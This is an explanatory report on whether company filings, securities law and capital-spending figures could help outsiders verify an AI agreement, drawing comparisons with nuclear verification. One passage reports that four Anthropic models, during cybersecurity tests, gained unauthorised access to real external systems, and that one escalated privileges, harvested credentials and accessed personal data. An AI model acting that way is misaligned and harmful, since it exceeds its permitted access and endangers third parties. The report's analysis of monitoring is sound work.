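# Corporate disclosures, securities filings and capital spending as sources for monitoring AI development

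## How watching AI companies differs from watching nuclear programmes

Corporate disclosures are the documents and statements in which a company describes its business to investors, regulators, customers and the public. They include annual accounts, stock-market filings, calls with financial analysts and technical papers about products. Investors read them to value companies. Researchers who follow artificial intelligence (AI) read them because private companies build the most capable AI systems and publish a good deal about what they spend, whom they buy from and what their products can do. If governments agreed to limit AI development, these disclosures might help people outside government judge whether the limits were being followed.

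An agreement on AI is usually compared to nuclear arms control. AI companies may be easier to monitor than nuclear weapons programmes, because they need investors and customers and have to tell them something, whereas states keep much of the detail of their nuclear programmes secret. But the difference is only partial, since private companies also build nuclear weapons, and researchers have been reading their accounts for decades.

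### Compute, training and inference

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Their main physical input is compute, the computing work that specialised chips do in large data centres.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. During training, chips pass text, images or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly. They repeat this for weeks or months, and the whole computation is called a training run. Developers do many runs that the public never hears about, including small experiments and failed attempts, before the final run that produces the released version.

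Inference means running a finished model. Each time somebody asks a chatbot a question, chips compute the answer without changing the model's weights. One answer costs little, but a popular model needs chips day and night for as long as the company sells it.

An agreement might cap the size of a training run but not limit inference, so anyone checking compliance would need to tell the two apart. But the same chips can do both, and a developer can switch them from one to the other by changing the software. The cost of a data centre therefore doesn't show whether it was used to train a new model or to answer customers. The distinction has also become less clear because much of reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, consists of inference. The model attempts large numbers of tasks, and the developer's software adjusts the weights according to how well it did.

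### Transparency and verification

Transparency means that a party says what it is doing, as when a developer publishes the amount of compute used for its newest model. Verification requires that someone else can check, without relying on the party's word, whether the statement is true and whether the party is following a rule.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, similarly holds that developers' reports on their own systems do not replace outside checks. The EU, the United States and China have all brought in rules or initiatives for such reporting. The board thinks a checker could establish several things now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and inference. The four methods it lists are auditors with access to the company, software records that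 are hard to falsify, measuring devices in the hardware, and legal protection for employees who speak up; they do not include reading the company's accounts.

That omission is reasonable. A company's account of itself is transparency, whatever the format. It gets closer to verification when it is backed by more than the company's goodwill, such as an outside auditor, a penalty for lying, or a supplier whose own accounts should match the company's.

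### How outsiders check a nuclear programme

Carlson's *Verifying the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons* describes official nuclear checks as a treaty, declarations and inspections. A state makes a legal commitment, for example not to use certain materials in weapons. It declares what material it holds and where. Inspectors, usually from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), then visit and compare the declaration with what they find.

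Inspectors who start from a declaration can miss whatever the state left out of it. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a Princeton workshop report, recounts how Iraq carried on undeclared nuclear work for years, mostly outside the scope of routine IAEA inspections. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, wanted ordinary citizens to fill the gap. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) defined societal verification as monitoring compliance with treaties "by means other than technological verification", with the whole community or broad groups of it taking part. He wanted a disarmament treaty to require every member state to make reporting violations both a right and a duty under its own law. As evidence that people would report, he cited a 1958 poll in six countries, in which 84 per cent of scientists and engineers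 and 69 per cent of everyone else said they were willing to. However, it is easier to tell a pollster this than to report a violation, and all six countries were democracies.

Rotblat also listed the signs that would reveal a secret programme. Known experts change jobs or stop publishing. An institution recruits more young engineers than its stated purpose needs, or buys certain equipment in bulk. Large listed companies routinely report their hiring and bulk buying, which is part of the appeal of using company disclosures to monitor AI.

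Governments never took up the legal duty. Negotiators of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for its members, did not agree to a proposed "Rotblat clause". Instead, a loose community of analysts developed in universities and campaign groups. They study commercial satellite images, trade records, technical publications and other online material, and they publish their conclusions. The Princeton workshop report describes the weaknesses of this work. Most of the analysts are in the United States and Western Europe, and they tend to look at the countries their own governments already worry about.

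Analysts who monitor nuclear programmes rely on images and trade records because states keep so much else secret, though some information about spending is public. Since 2020, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons has used official public information to publish a yearly assessment of what the nine nuclear-armed states spend (ICAN, 2026). The United States announces many of its weapons contracts. States are much more secretive about the number, design and condition of the warheads this money produces.

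### The argument for checking AI through company disclosures

Someone who hopes to check an AI agreement by reading what companies publish has to accept something like the following.

1. Private firms build most frontier AI.
2. The law makes those firms disclose.
3. What they disclose bears on what an agreement would limit.
4. The disclosures are true enough to rely on.
5. The firms withhold little that matters.
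6. So outsiders can check compliance.

Each premise can be partly true, and may hold for one term of an agreement but not for another. For example, disclosures could be highly relevant to a limit on total computing capacity but barely relevant to a ban on a particular kind of experiment. Outsiders need only one true and relevant disclosure to catch a violation, but to confirm that a company is complying, they need to know that it has left out nothing important. Confirming compliance therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise.

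The first premise is roughly accurate. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that only a small number of companies have the computing power, resources and proprietary tools to develop frontier AI. A government could be running a large secret project, which company accounts would be unlikely to reveal. But the premise is also meant to explain why AI should be easier to monitor than nuclear weapons, and the nuclear industry is an awkward precedent for that argument.

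### What company reports show about nuclear contractors

The Pantex Plant in Texas is the main American site for assembling nuclear weapons. A joint venture led by BWX Technologies, a publicly traded company, has run it since October 2024. ArianeGroup, which Airbus and Safran own equally, builds the missiles for France's nuclear submarines. *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026) profiles 25 such companies and finds 301 financial institutions with significant holdings in them or loans to them. The study is the latest in the *Don't Bank on the Bomb* series, in which ICAN and the Dutch peace organisation PAX name nuclear weapons producers and the banks and funds that finance them.

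Company accounts supply only part of each profile. Revenue figures come from annual results, and the names of shareholders and lenders come from annual reports, company registers, pension funds' lists of holdings and commercial financial databases. For the American firms, the value of each contract comes largely from the customer, through the Pentagon's contract announcements and the federal spending website. Where the customer publishes little, the profiles contain less detail. Muñoz and Snyder say that reliable information on companies and contracts in China and India is very difficult to obtain, and Russia has no full profile.

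Even good contract data needs careful handling, because the published sums are mostly the maximum a contract could pay. In 2022 the US Air Force gave BAE Systems an 18-year contract worth $12 billion to support its land-based nuclear missiles. It cancelled the contract in August 2024 after rival bidders protested, and BAE carried on in the meantime under the old terms. A contract to run the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, with a potential value of $93.3 billion, is listed in full under each of Amentum, Bechtel and BWX Technologies, with no indication of how the partners divide the money. The investor figures cover whole companies, not just their nuclear work. The study lists Boeing nuclear contracts with a total potential value of roughly $615 million, but counts $77.6 billion of shareholdings in the company. It includes the full amount on the grounds that money lent to a company or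 invested in it supports the whole company, without claiming that all of it pays for nuclear work.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reads many of the same accounts for a different purpose. Since 1989 its arms-industry database has tracked large companies' military sales, combining nuclear and conventional. According to its *Sources and methods*, SIPRI takes total revenue from annual reports and looks for a defence figure. Some companies state one, using their own definition, while others report on a "defence" division that may include civilian business. When a company reports neither, SIPRI sometimes estimates the figure from contract awards, known programmes and remarks by company officials.

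The results are useful but uneven. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2024* (Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, 2025) marks the arms revenues of eleven of the hundred companies as highly uncertain estimates. Bechtel and SpaceX, neither of which had listed shares in 2024, are among them. So is China National Nuclear Corporation, the successor to the ministry that built China's first atomic bomb. Military work is estimated at only 4.3 per cent of the corporation's revenue. Honeywell's accounts are much better, but they can still mislead. Arms made up 16 per cent of its sales in 2024, and few readers would guess from that figure that a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia National Laboratories, a centre of American warhead engineering.

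The two trackers sometimes disagree. China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation says it is the country's only maker of intercontinental nuclear missiles. Muñoz and Snyder put its 2024 revenue at $9.6 billion, while Scarazzato and colleagues put it at $34.1 billion and attribute $10.2 billion of that to arms. The smaller total is probably an estimate of the military business alone, but such a large gap for one of the world's most important missile makers suggests that outsiders have little information.

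How much outsiders can learn about a company depends a lot on who owns it. Amentum, which helps run the Nevada nuclear test site and the Livermore laboratory, was on the *Don't Bank on the Bomb* watchlist while private equity firms owned it. Its shares began trading publicly after a merger in September 2024, and the next study included a full profile of it, with a table of lenders and shareholders. Information can also become unavailable. SIPRI used to separately list seven Russian arms makers that belong to the state holding company Rostec, but since 2022 a lack of data has forced it to list Rostec instead.

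Companies may also contradict themselves. The Indian engineering group Larsen & Toubro has said since 2021 that it makes neither nuclear weapons nor systems to deliver them. But until at least March 2023, its website said it had designed and produced the launch system for the Dhanush, a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. The company still runs a factory for "Strategic Weapon Platforms". Muñoz and Snyder could not work out whether that equipment is for the nuclear arsenal, and left the company on their watchlist. Outsiders caught the inconsistency by comparing two public statements, which is a success for the method, but they could not resolve it.

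Decades of this work have produced a decent picture of who gets paid and roughly how much, at least for the United States, Britain and France, but little information about the weapons. The BWX Technologies profile shows who runs Pantex, for how long and for what sum, and the rest of the study shows which types of warhead the plant handles, but not how many leave it in a year. Muñoz and Snyder themselves warn of "a marked lack of official information" on the production and stockpiling of nuclear weapons. Accounts record money by company and by division, and without facts that the customer classifies, nobody can use those figures to count the objects that arms treaties limit.

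So private firms' involvement does not by itself make a programme visible. If AI is different, it is because of who controls the work. A nuclear contractor builds what one government orders, often in a plant that the government owns, and the government decides what it may disclose. A frontier developer chooses its own projects, raises most of its money from private sources and sells the result to the public. A stronger version of the first premise is therefore more useful, namely that private firms finance, own and sell most frontier AI as well as building it. That is still broadly true, though the military side of the industry is growing quickly. SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) reports that two AI-focused companies, Anduril and Palantir, entered the Top 100 for the first time, with arms revenues up by 115 and 67 per cent in a year. As a developer does more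 of its work for defence ministries, its disclosures will become more like a nuclear contractor's.

### Plutonium and chips

The materials also differ. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a few kinds of plant can make and which have few civilian uses. Inspectors can weigh these materials, and the IAEA compares the amount at a plant with the plant's records. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. Holding undeclared material is an offence, whatever the owner meant to do with it.

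AI chips are commercial goods that manufacturers sell by the million. The chip that trains a frontier model can also answer customers' questions, simulate the weather or search for new drugs, and owning it is not wrong in itself. Nuclear trackers avoid this difficulty by focusing on special-purpose equipment. SIPRI counts only goods designed specifically for military use and leaves out general-purpose ones, such as office computers. *Don't Bank on the Bomb* gives full profiles to companies that make key components for nuclear weapons or run the plants and laboratories behind them, but puts Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose El Capitan supercomputer runs simulations for the American stockpile, on its watchlist. An AI agreement would most likely try to count general-purpose computers, so its monitors could not exclude them in the same way.

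Counting chips is still feasible up to a point. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, and that the large data centres that house them are hard to hide. But it also notes that smugglers can divert chips and developers can rent capacity in another country. Chips are easier than plutonium to track through company accounts because they are bought and sold commercially. Each sale is revenue for the maker and usually an investment for the buyer, and both may have to report it. Bomb-grade plutonium has no open market and leaves no such financial records. These records can indicate how many chips were bought, but not what the owner does with them.

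Checks on AI can also be less precise. Rotblat thought that verification that was 90 to 95 per cent effective was good enough for most weapons but not for a ban on nuclear ones, because a state that hid even a few warheads could blackmail all the others. A frontier training run takes tens of thousands of chips, so an outside estimate that missed a few hundred would do little harm, and the rough figures in company accounts could be useful. The acceptable error will shrink as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and company accounts do not report the size of that reduction.

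## Who must file, and what securities law makes them say

Monitoring AI through company disclosures only works if the law requires AI developers to disclose, and in the United States it often doesn't. A company that stays out of the public markets can train frontier models, employ thousands of people and earn billions of dollars without publishing any accounts.

### When a company has to file

A company must file public reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, once it sells shares to the general public or lists them on a stock exchange. It must also file if it has more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who are not "accredited", which roughly means wealthy or financially expert. Companies can easily stay below these shareholder thresholds because employees who received their shares as pay do not count,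 and a fund that pools many people's money usually counts as one holder.

A private company that sells shares to selected investors generally files only Form D, a short notice naming its executives and directors and the amount raised. It can therefore raise large sums before fuller disclosure rules apply. Anthropic published no prospectus until October 2026, but by the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the company's finances (Parekh, 2026).

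The duty to file therefore depends on how a company raises money, not on what it builds. Frontier developers need so much capital that many will probably go public. But a developer with a rich enough owner can stay private indefinitely, and a listed company can go private if someone buys all its shares.

### What the documents contain

The prospectus, filed on Form S-1, is often the most informative document a company produces, because it introduces the business to people who know little about it. It describes the business, the main risks, the ownership structure and executives' pay, and includes audited accounts, with important contracts attached.

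A registration statement also changes before it takes effect. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October with the third-quarter results still blank. The company filled them in a week later, and Rijo (2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the quarter in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) came on 17 November, a day before the SEC declared the registration effective. That declaration is not an endorsement, and Anthropic has to tell buyers on the cover page that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

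After listing, an American company files an annual report (Form 10-K) with audited accounts and an updated list of risks. For each of the other three quarters, it files a shorter report (Form 10-Q) with accounts that an auditor has reviewed but not fully audited. It must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of any event on a fixed list, which includes signing a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, replacing the auditor, losing a director or top executive, and suffering a material cyberattack. Starting a large training run and finding that a model is dangerous are not on the list.

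Most large companies also hold earnings calls, in which executives take questions from financial analysts. No law requires these calls, but the SEC's Regulation FD stops companies from giving important information to analysts in private, so companies normally let anyone listen. Monitors find the calls useful because executives sometimes answer questions that no form covers, such as how quickly a new data centre is filling up.

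### Which AI companies file

| Companies | Status in December 2026 | What they publish for investors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Alphabet (Google), Amazon, Meta, Oracle | Listed in the US | Annual, quarterly and event reports |
| Nvidia | Listed in the US | The same, from the main chip supplier's side |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Listed in the US since June 2026 | Prospectus, then the same reports |
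| Anthropic | Listed in the US since 19 November 2026 | Prospectus; first annual report due by the end of March 2027 |
| OpenAI | Private, with a confidential draft prospectus at the SEC | No public prospectus or accounts |
| Smaller private laboratories, such as Safe Superintelligence | Private | Usually just a Form D when they raise money |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Prospectus, annual and half-year reports |
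| ByteDance and DeepSeek | Private, based in China | No prospectus or investor reports |

A year earlier, none of the specialist American laboratories had filed a public prospectus. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June offering. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion, the largest offering in history. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 the day before trading began (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI is the largest remaining American gap in public filings, and Parekh puts its offering in 2027.

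Being on the list does not make a company's AI work visible. Alphabet reports on a group that also sells advertising and runs YouTube, while xAI's results are included in those of a rocket and satellite business. A company's size also affects what it must disclose. Tsai (2026) quotes nine-month revenue of $33.24 billion for Anthropic in *Anthropic S-1*. A $1 billion project would be about 3 per cent of that, but only about 0.25 per cent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, which exceeded $400 billion. Anthropic might therefore have to discuss with its investors a project that Alphabet could probably leave out.

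Filings cover Chinese developers less completely. Z.ai and MiniMax publish accounts in Hong Kong. Alibaba and Baidu, which also develop models, are listed in New York, where the SEC lets foreign companies file annual reports without the quarterly ones it requires from American companies. But a monitor who relied on filings would learn very little about ByteDance or DeepSeek, and an agreement between the United States and China would need to cover both companies. Using filings, outsiders could check American companies much more closely than Chinese ones.

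### What counts as material

For companies that do file, many of the SEC's disclosure rules apply only to "material" facts, a term the Supreme Court has defined in two main cases.

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), TSC's board had asked shareholders to approve a sale to National Industries, which already owned about a third of the company. A shareholder complained that the proxy statement left out facts about how much control National had. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote, meaning that it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test, under which a fact would be material if a shareholder *might* find it important, because it worried that managers afraid of liability would bury shareholders in trivia.

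*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, and then announced a merger. People who had sold their shares in the meantime sued. The Court applied the *TSC* standard and held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is, balanced against how large its effect on the company would be. A merger can transform a small company, so talks about one may be material even when they will probably fail.

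The *Basic* opinion also states that "[s]ilence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading". A company may therefore keep quiet about even a highly material fact, unless a rule requires it to disclose that fact or its silence would turn something it has already said into a half-truth.

### The test in numbers

The Court set no numerical cut-off and did not expect judges to do calculations, but an example with invented figures shows how the balancing works. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and faces these possible events in the coming year.

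| Event | Probability | Loss to shareholders | Expected loss | Share of company value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large customer leaves | 40% | $5 billion | $2 billion | 0.2% |
| A court blocks sales of the main model | 3% | $400 billion | $12 billion | 1.2% |
| An AI accident kills a million people and bankrupts the company | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | 0.1% |

The court order matters most to investors, although it is much less likely than losing the customer. The accident matters least to them because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. At $10 million a life, a little below the figures American agencies use, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss to society would be 0.1 per cent of that, or $10 billion, which is ten times shareholders' expected loss. If the accident killed ten million people, society's expected loss would rise to $100 billion,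 while shareholders' would still be $1 billion.

Under *Basic*, a court weighs an event against the company's own activity, although investors have good reasons to care about its wider effects. An accident could kill them, and it would cost large pension funds far more than their stake in one developer, because they own shares across the whole economy. In practice, companies do warn about remote disasters, because a warning does them little harm. They are much less likely to disclose how probable they think the disaster is, or what they found when they looked.

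### Where investors and monitors want different things

Suppose an agreement caps the size of training runs, and a developer with $60 billion in yearly revenue secretly exceeds the cap. The run costs $300 million, or 0.5 per cent of revenue. Accountants often use 5 per cent of a relevant total as a rough first test of what is material, and on cost alone this run falls well below that. The developer would correctly record the cost as part of its research spending, and its filings would not show the run separately.

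The breach could still be material because of the penalty. Say the law implementing the agreement lets a regulator halt sales for six months, which would cost $30 billion in revenue, and the company sees a 10 per cent chance of getting caught. The expected loss is $3 billion, or 5 per cent of yearly revenue. If the only penalty is a $10 million fine, the expected loss is $1 million and no investor would care. Better concealment also makes the violation less material by this measure, because if the company hides the run well enough to cut the chance of discovery to 1 per cent, the expected loss from the six-month halt falls to $300 million.

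Securities law partly addresses this. In a 1999 bulletin, SEC staff told companies not to judge materiality by percentages alone, and warned that a small misstatement may be material if it hides an unlawful transaction. But the bulletin covers misstatements in the accounts, and here the accounts are accurate. Companies also have no general duty to report their own undetected offences, as a federal appeals court said in a 2014 case against the bank UBS.

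Lawmakers can get around this by requiring companies to disclose a specific activity whatever its size. Since 2012, American law has required listed companies to report certain dealings with Iran, with no materiality threshold. Congress could write a similar rule for training runs above a treaty limit. That would give monitors a direct statement to check, but it would not cover private companies, and a developer willing to break the limit might also lie about it.

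A dangerous capability is harder to classify. If tests showed that a model was very good at breaking into computer networks, a monitor would urgently need to know which model it was, the date and how it performed. An investor might even see the result as good news, since the company could use the same skill to sell security products. The 8-K rule on cyberattacks would not apply, because it concerns attacks on the company's own systems. The company could wait for its next regular report and describe the problem there in general terms.

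Anthropic did report something of this kind in its prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) recounts that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. The disclosure is valuable to investors, but its timing depended on a share sale.

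In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" safety team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI was private, and the public found out from departing staff and the press. A listed company might not have had to report it either. The event rules cover directors and the most senior executives, which usually leaves out the head of a research team, and the team's salaries are tiny next to a frontier developer's other costs.

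Dissolving the safety team would matter more at a company that had advertised its safety work to investors, since it could make earlier statements misleading. Anthropic, which presents safety as part of what it sells, would find it harder to stay silent than a rival that had never mentioned safety. This makes sense as investor protection but is a problem for monitoring, because developers that disclose little about safety have few statements to correct.

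Investors want to know whether the company will lose value, while monitors want to know whether it broke a rule or created a danger. Both care about the same facts when the penalty is large and likely, because it would then lower the company's value. An agreement with strong enforcement would therefore improve what companies tell their investors, but a weakly enforced one could leave their filings almost unchanged.

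### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus is a good test of how much disclosure the risk rules can produce, because the company was unusually willing to discuss danger. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), identifies nine risk factors about safety, six of them about the AI itself.

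In the most quoted passage, Anthropic writes that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full. The company also admits that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got round them.

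Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes another warning, that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic wrote this for shareholders, who might have to bear uninsured losses, but it also implies that victims might never receive full compensation.

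Anthropic also writes that its models produce "a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". This includes safety research. If those models were misaligned, meaning they acted against their developers' intentions, they could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to the amended prospectus, the company's model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of code contributions in September. Average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

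A monitor should handle these numbers with care because they measure the volume of code, which can grow much faster than useful progress. They also depend on the baseline. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a voluntary publication on the same trend, reported that the company's engineers shipped 8 times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Both figures can be right, since the periods differ. But an agreement that limited how far AI may automate AI research would need one fixed measure, and no securities rule sets one.

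On 2 November Anthropic added a more useful disclosure to the risk section, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 translates in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). Anthropic admits that it has in the past failed to notice promptly when its development sped up a great deal, and that it might do so again. This should worry anyone who hopes to monitor AI through filings. Anthropic noticed late even though it can see every experiment it runs, and an outsider reading a report weeks after the quarter ends will normally notice even later.

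The new text also refers to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for matching safeguards to capabilities. Based on internal estimates and what it expects of future models, Anthropic thinks it could soon meet the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. It had concluded that no existing model met the definition, though it was still assessing the data. A named threshold and a statement of how near the company is to it are close to what a monitor would want, but Anthropic both wrote the threshold and decides when it has reached it. The company added that it did not expect to be able to let Claude build new frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision, which is a forecast about what will be safe rather than a promise.

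### What Anthropic may have played down

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's warnings are too mild, though most press coverage treated them as extreme. He says the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most problems of controlling its models as ordinary, and downplays both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads "closing the loop", or having AI develop its own successors, as the core business plan, and says Anthropic tells investors it will lose to rivals if it does not do this.

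Nolan's complaint about the wording is persuasive. He notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. The sentence on existential risk mentions concerns inside the company but omits Amodei's name and estimate. Under *Basic*, which weighs an event's probability and magnitude, a 10 per cent chance of losing everything is about as material as a risk can be. Anthropic's lawyers could reply that his estimate is already public and therefore part of the "total mix". That may be a good legal answer, but someone who read only the sentence on existential risk would badly underestimate how worried Amodei is.

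Filings can also leave out spending on safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report on a September draft, notes that Anthropic called its safety work resource-intensive without disclosing what it cost. Earlier that month, the company had voluntarily disclosed that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. The voluntary statement therefore gave monitors more information about safety resources than the draft of a legally required document.

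Some sceptics worry instead that Anthropic exaggerates. IT之家 points out that a prospectus is partly promotional, and that a warning about self-improving AI may also be a sales pitch. The two criticisms can both be true, because a company selling shares has reasons to sound both powerful and safe. It may overstate how fast its models are improving and understate how badly things could go.

### How other companies describe AI risk

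Few companies write nearly this much about AI risk. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies filed with the SEC across five years. The share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often. Many passages were generic or gave no detail on what the company was doing about the risk.

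The Conference Board, a business research group, found in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72 per cent of the large companies in that index disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12 per cent in 2023. Damage to reputation was the most common concern, at 38 per cent, followed by cybersecurity at 20 per cent.

Both studies measure how often companies mention the subject, which is a poor guide to how dangerous their AI is. Most of these companies buy AI from someone else. Lawyers also copy each other's warnings, so a rising count may mostly reflect that copying.

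Changes in one company's wording are probably more informative than the total. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared American companies' quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier ones. Most firms repeated their earlier wording. Shares in firms that made large changes tended to do worse afterwards, and an investor who bet against those firms and bought the ones that changed little could have beaten the market by up to 1.88 percentage points a month. The study was not about AI, but its method can be applied to AI disclosures. The few sentences Anthropic added on 2 November were more useful to monitors than most of the 93 pages around them, and software can find such edits in minutes.

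### Plans for less frequent reporting

Comparing reports works best when companies file them often, but the SEC may soon let them file less often. In May 2026 it proposed letting listed companies report every six months instead of every quarter. This was still a proposal in late November, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), in which Wharton accounting professors argue that the SEC overstates the proposal's benefits and understates its harms.

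The CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, and two other investor groups also warned that half-yearly filings would widen information gaps, according to *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026). *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), published by the campaign Keep It Quarterly, counts over 200,000 public comments and cites a university tracker that found 99 per cent of them opposed the change. People who write to a regulator are not a random sample, and campaigners had urged them to write, so the percentage is weak evidence of opinion in general. The SEC's chairman replied that the letters reflected a misunderstanding.

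The SEC has required only half-yearly reports before, from 1955 until 1970, when it moved to quarterly ones. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, fears that giving companies a choice would make reporting less standardised. For monitoring AI, this could be as damaging as the delay, because anyone adding up several developers' spending needs figures for the same months.

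A large company has 40 days after a quarter ends to file its report. If it greatly expanded its research spending in January, outsiders would see the first figures by about 10 May. With half-yearly reports and the same 40 days, they would wait until about 9 August. A developer could start and finish a major training run in that time. Companies would still have to file event reports, and many would probably keep publishing quarterly results because their investors want them, but companies with something to hide could stop publishing those results.

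The SEC is also considering shorter reports. In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for public comment on cutting back Regulation S-K, the rules for everything in a filing except the accounts, so that companies could concentrate on what is material. Investors may well benefit, since few of them want to read 93 pages of risks. Monitors would lose information if companies dropped details that matter only to monitors. The SEC can't use this review to remove the rule on dealings with Iran, because Congress wrote it into law. That is a reason to put any similar rule for training runs in a statute.

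## Capital spending and what the figures count

Compute is the largest cost of frontier AI, so spending on chips and data centres is the best guide in a company's accounts to how much compute it controls. Much of this spending is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings, power equipment and servers. Listed companies report capex every quarter, but news stories often treat ten-year contracts and plans that nobody has financed yet as equivalent to it.

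### Announced, committed, spent and installed

Announced money is what a company says it plans to spend, and the plan is usually not binding. Committed money is what it has signed contracts to pay, though some contracts allow it to cancel. Money counts as spent once the company has paid it, or has received the goods and owes the bill. Equipment counts as installed once it is in a building with power and cooling, and only then can it train a model. Installation can come years after the announcement.

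In September 2025, the chip maker Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, which would use about as much power as ten large nuclear reactors produce. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt came into service. In its quarterly report two months later, Nvidia warned investors that there was no assurance it would reach a definitive agreement, though many people had taken the letter to be a $100 billion deal. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Nvidia was putting $30 billion into its new funding round, and in March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a $100 billion investment would probably not happen. Anyone who had included the full sum in a tally of AI spending would have had to remove most of it within six months. Such a tally could also count money twice, since OpenAI might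 use Nvidia's investment to buy Nvidia's chips.

Other announcements have proved more reliable. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build computing infrastructure in the United States, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, a case study published in August 2026, identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the buildout. Lenders had committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and about $15.2 billion to build five data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. But they were releasing the chip money in about 16 stages as the racks arrived, and were expected to have paid out only around $24 billion of it by summer 2027. When the study was published, the project was therefore almost fully financed, but most of its equipment had not arrived.

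Because of this delay, contracts and loans give monitors a year or more of warning before new capacity starts working. Capacity also keeps growing for some time after companies stop ordering. If governments capped each developer's total compute from a certain date, they would have to decide what to do about equipment already on order.

### How companies define capex

The five American companies that spend the most on data centres do not all count the same things as capex, mainly because they treat leases differently. Under American accounting rules, a finance lease is close to a purchase, because the company uses the asset for most of its useful life or pays nearly all of its value in rent. An operating lease is closer to ordinary renting.

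The same servers can add different amounts to reported capex, depending on how a company counts finance leases. Suppose a company takes $5 billion of servers on a five-year finance lease. Microsoft would count the whole $5 billion in the quarter the lease began. Meta would count only its repayments of principal, roughly $250 million a quarter. Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle report the cash they pay for property and equipment, so the lease would add nothing to their figures.

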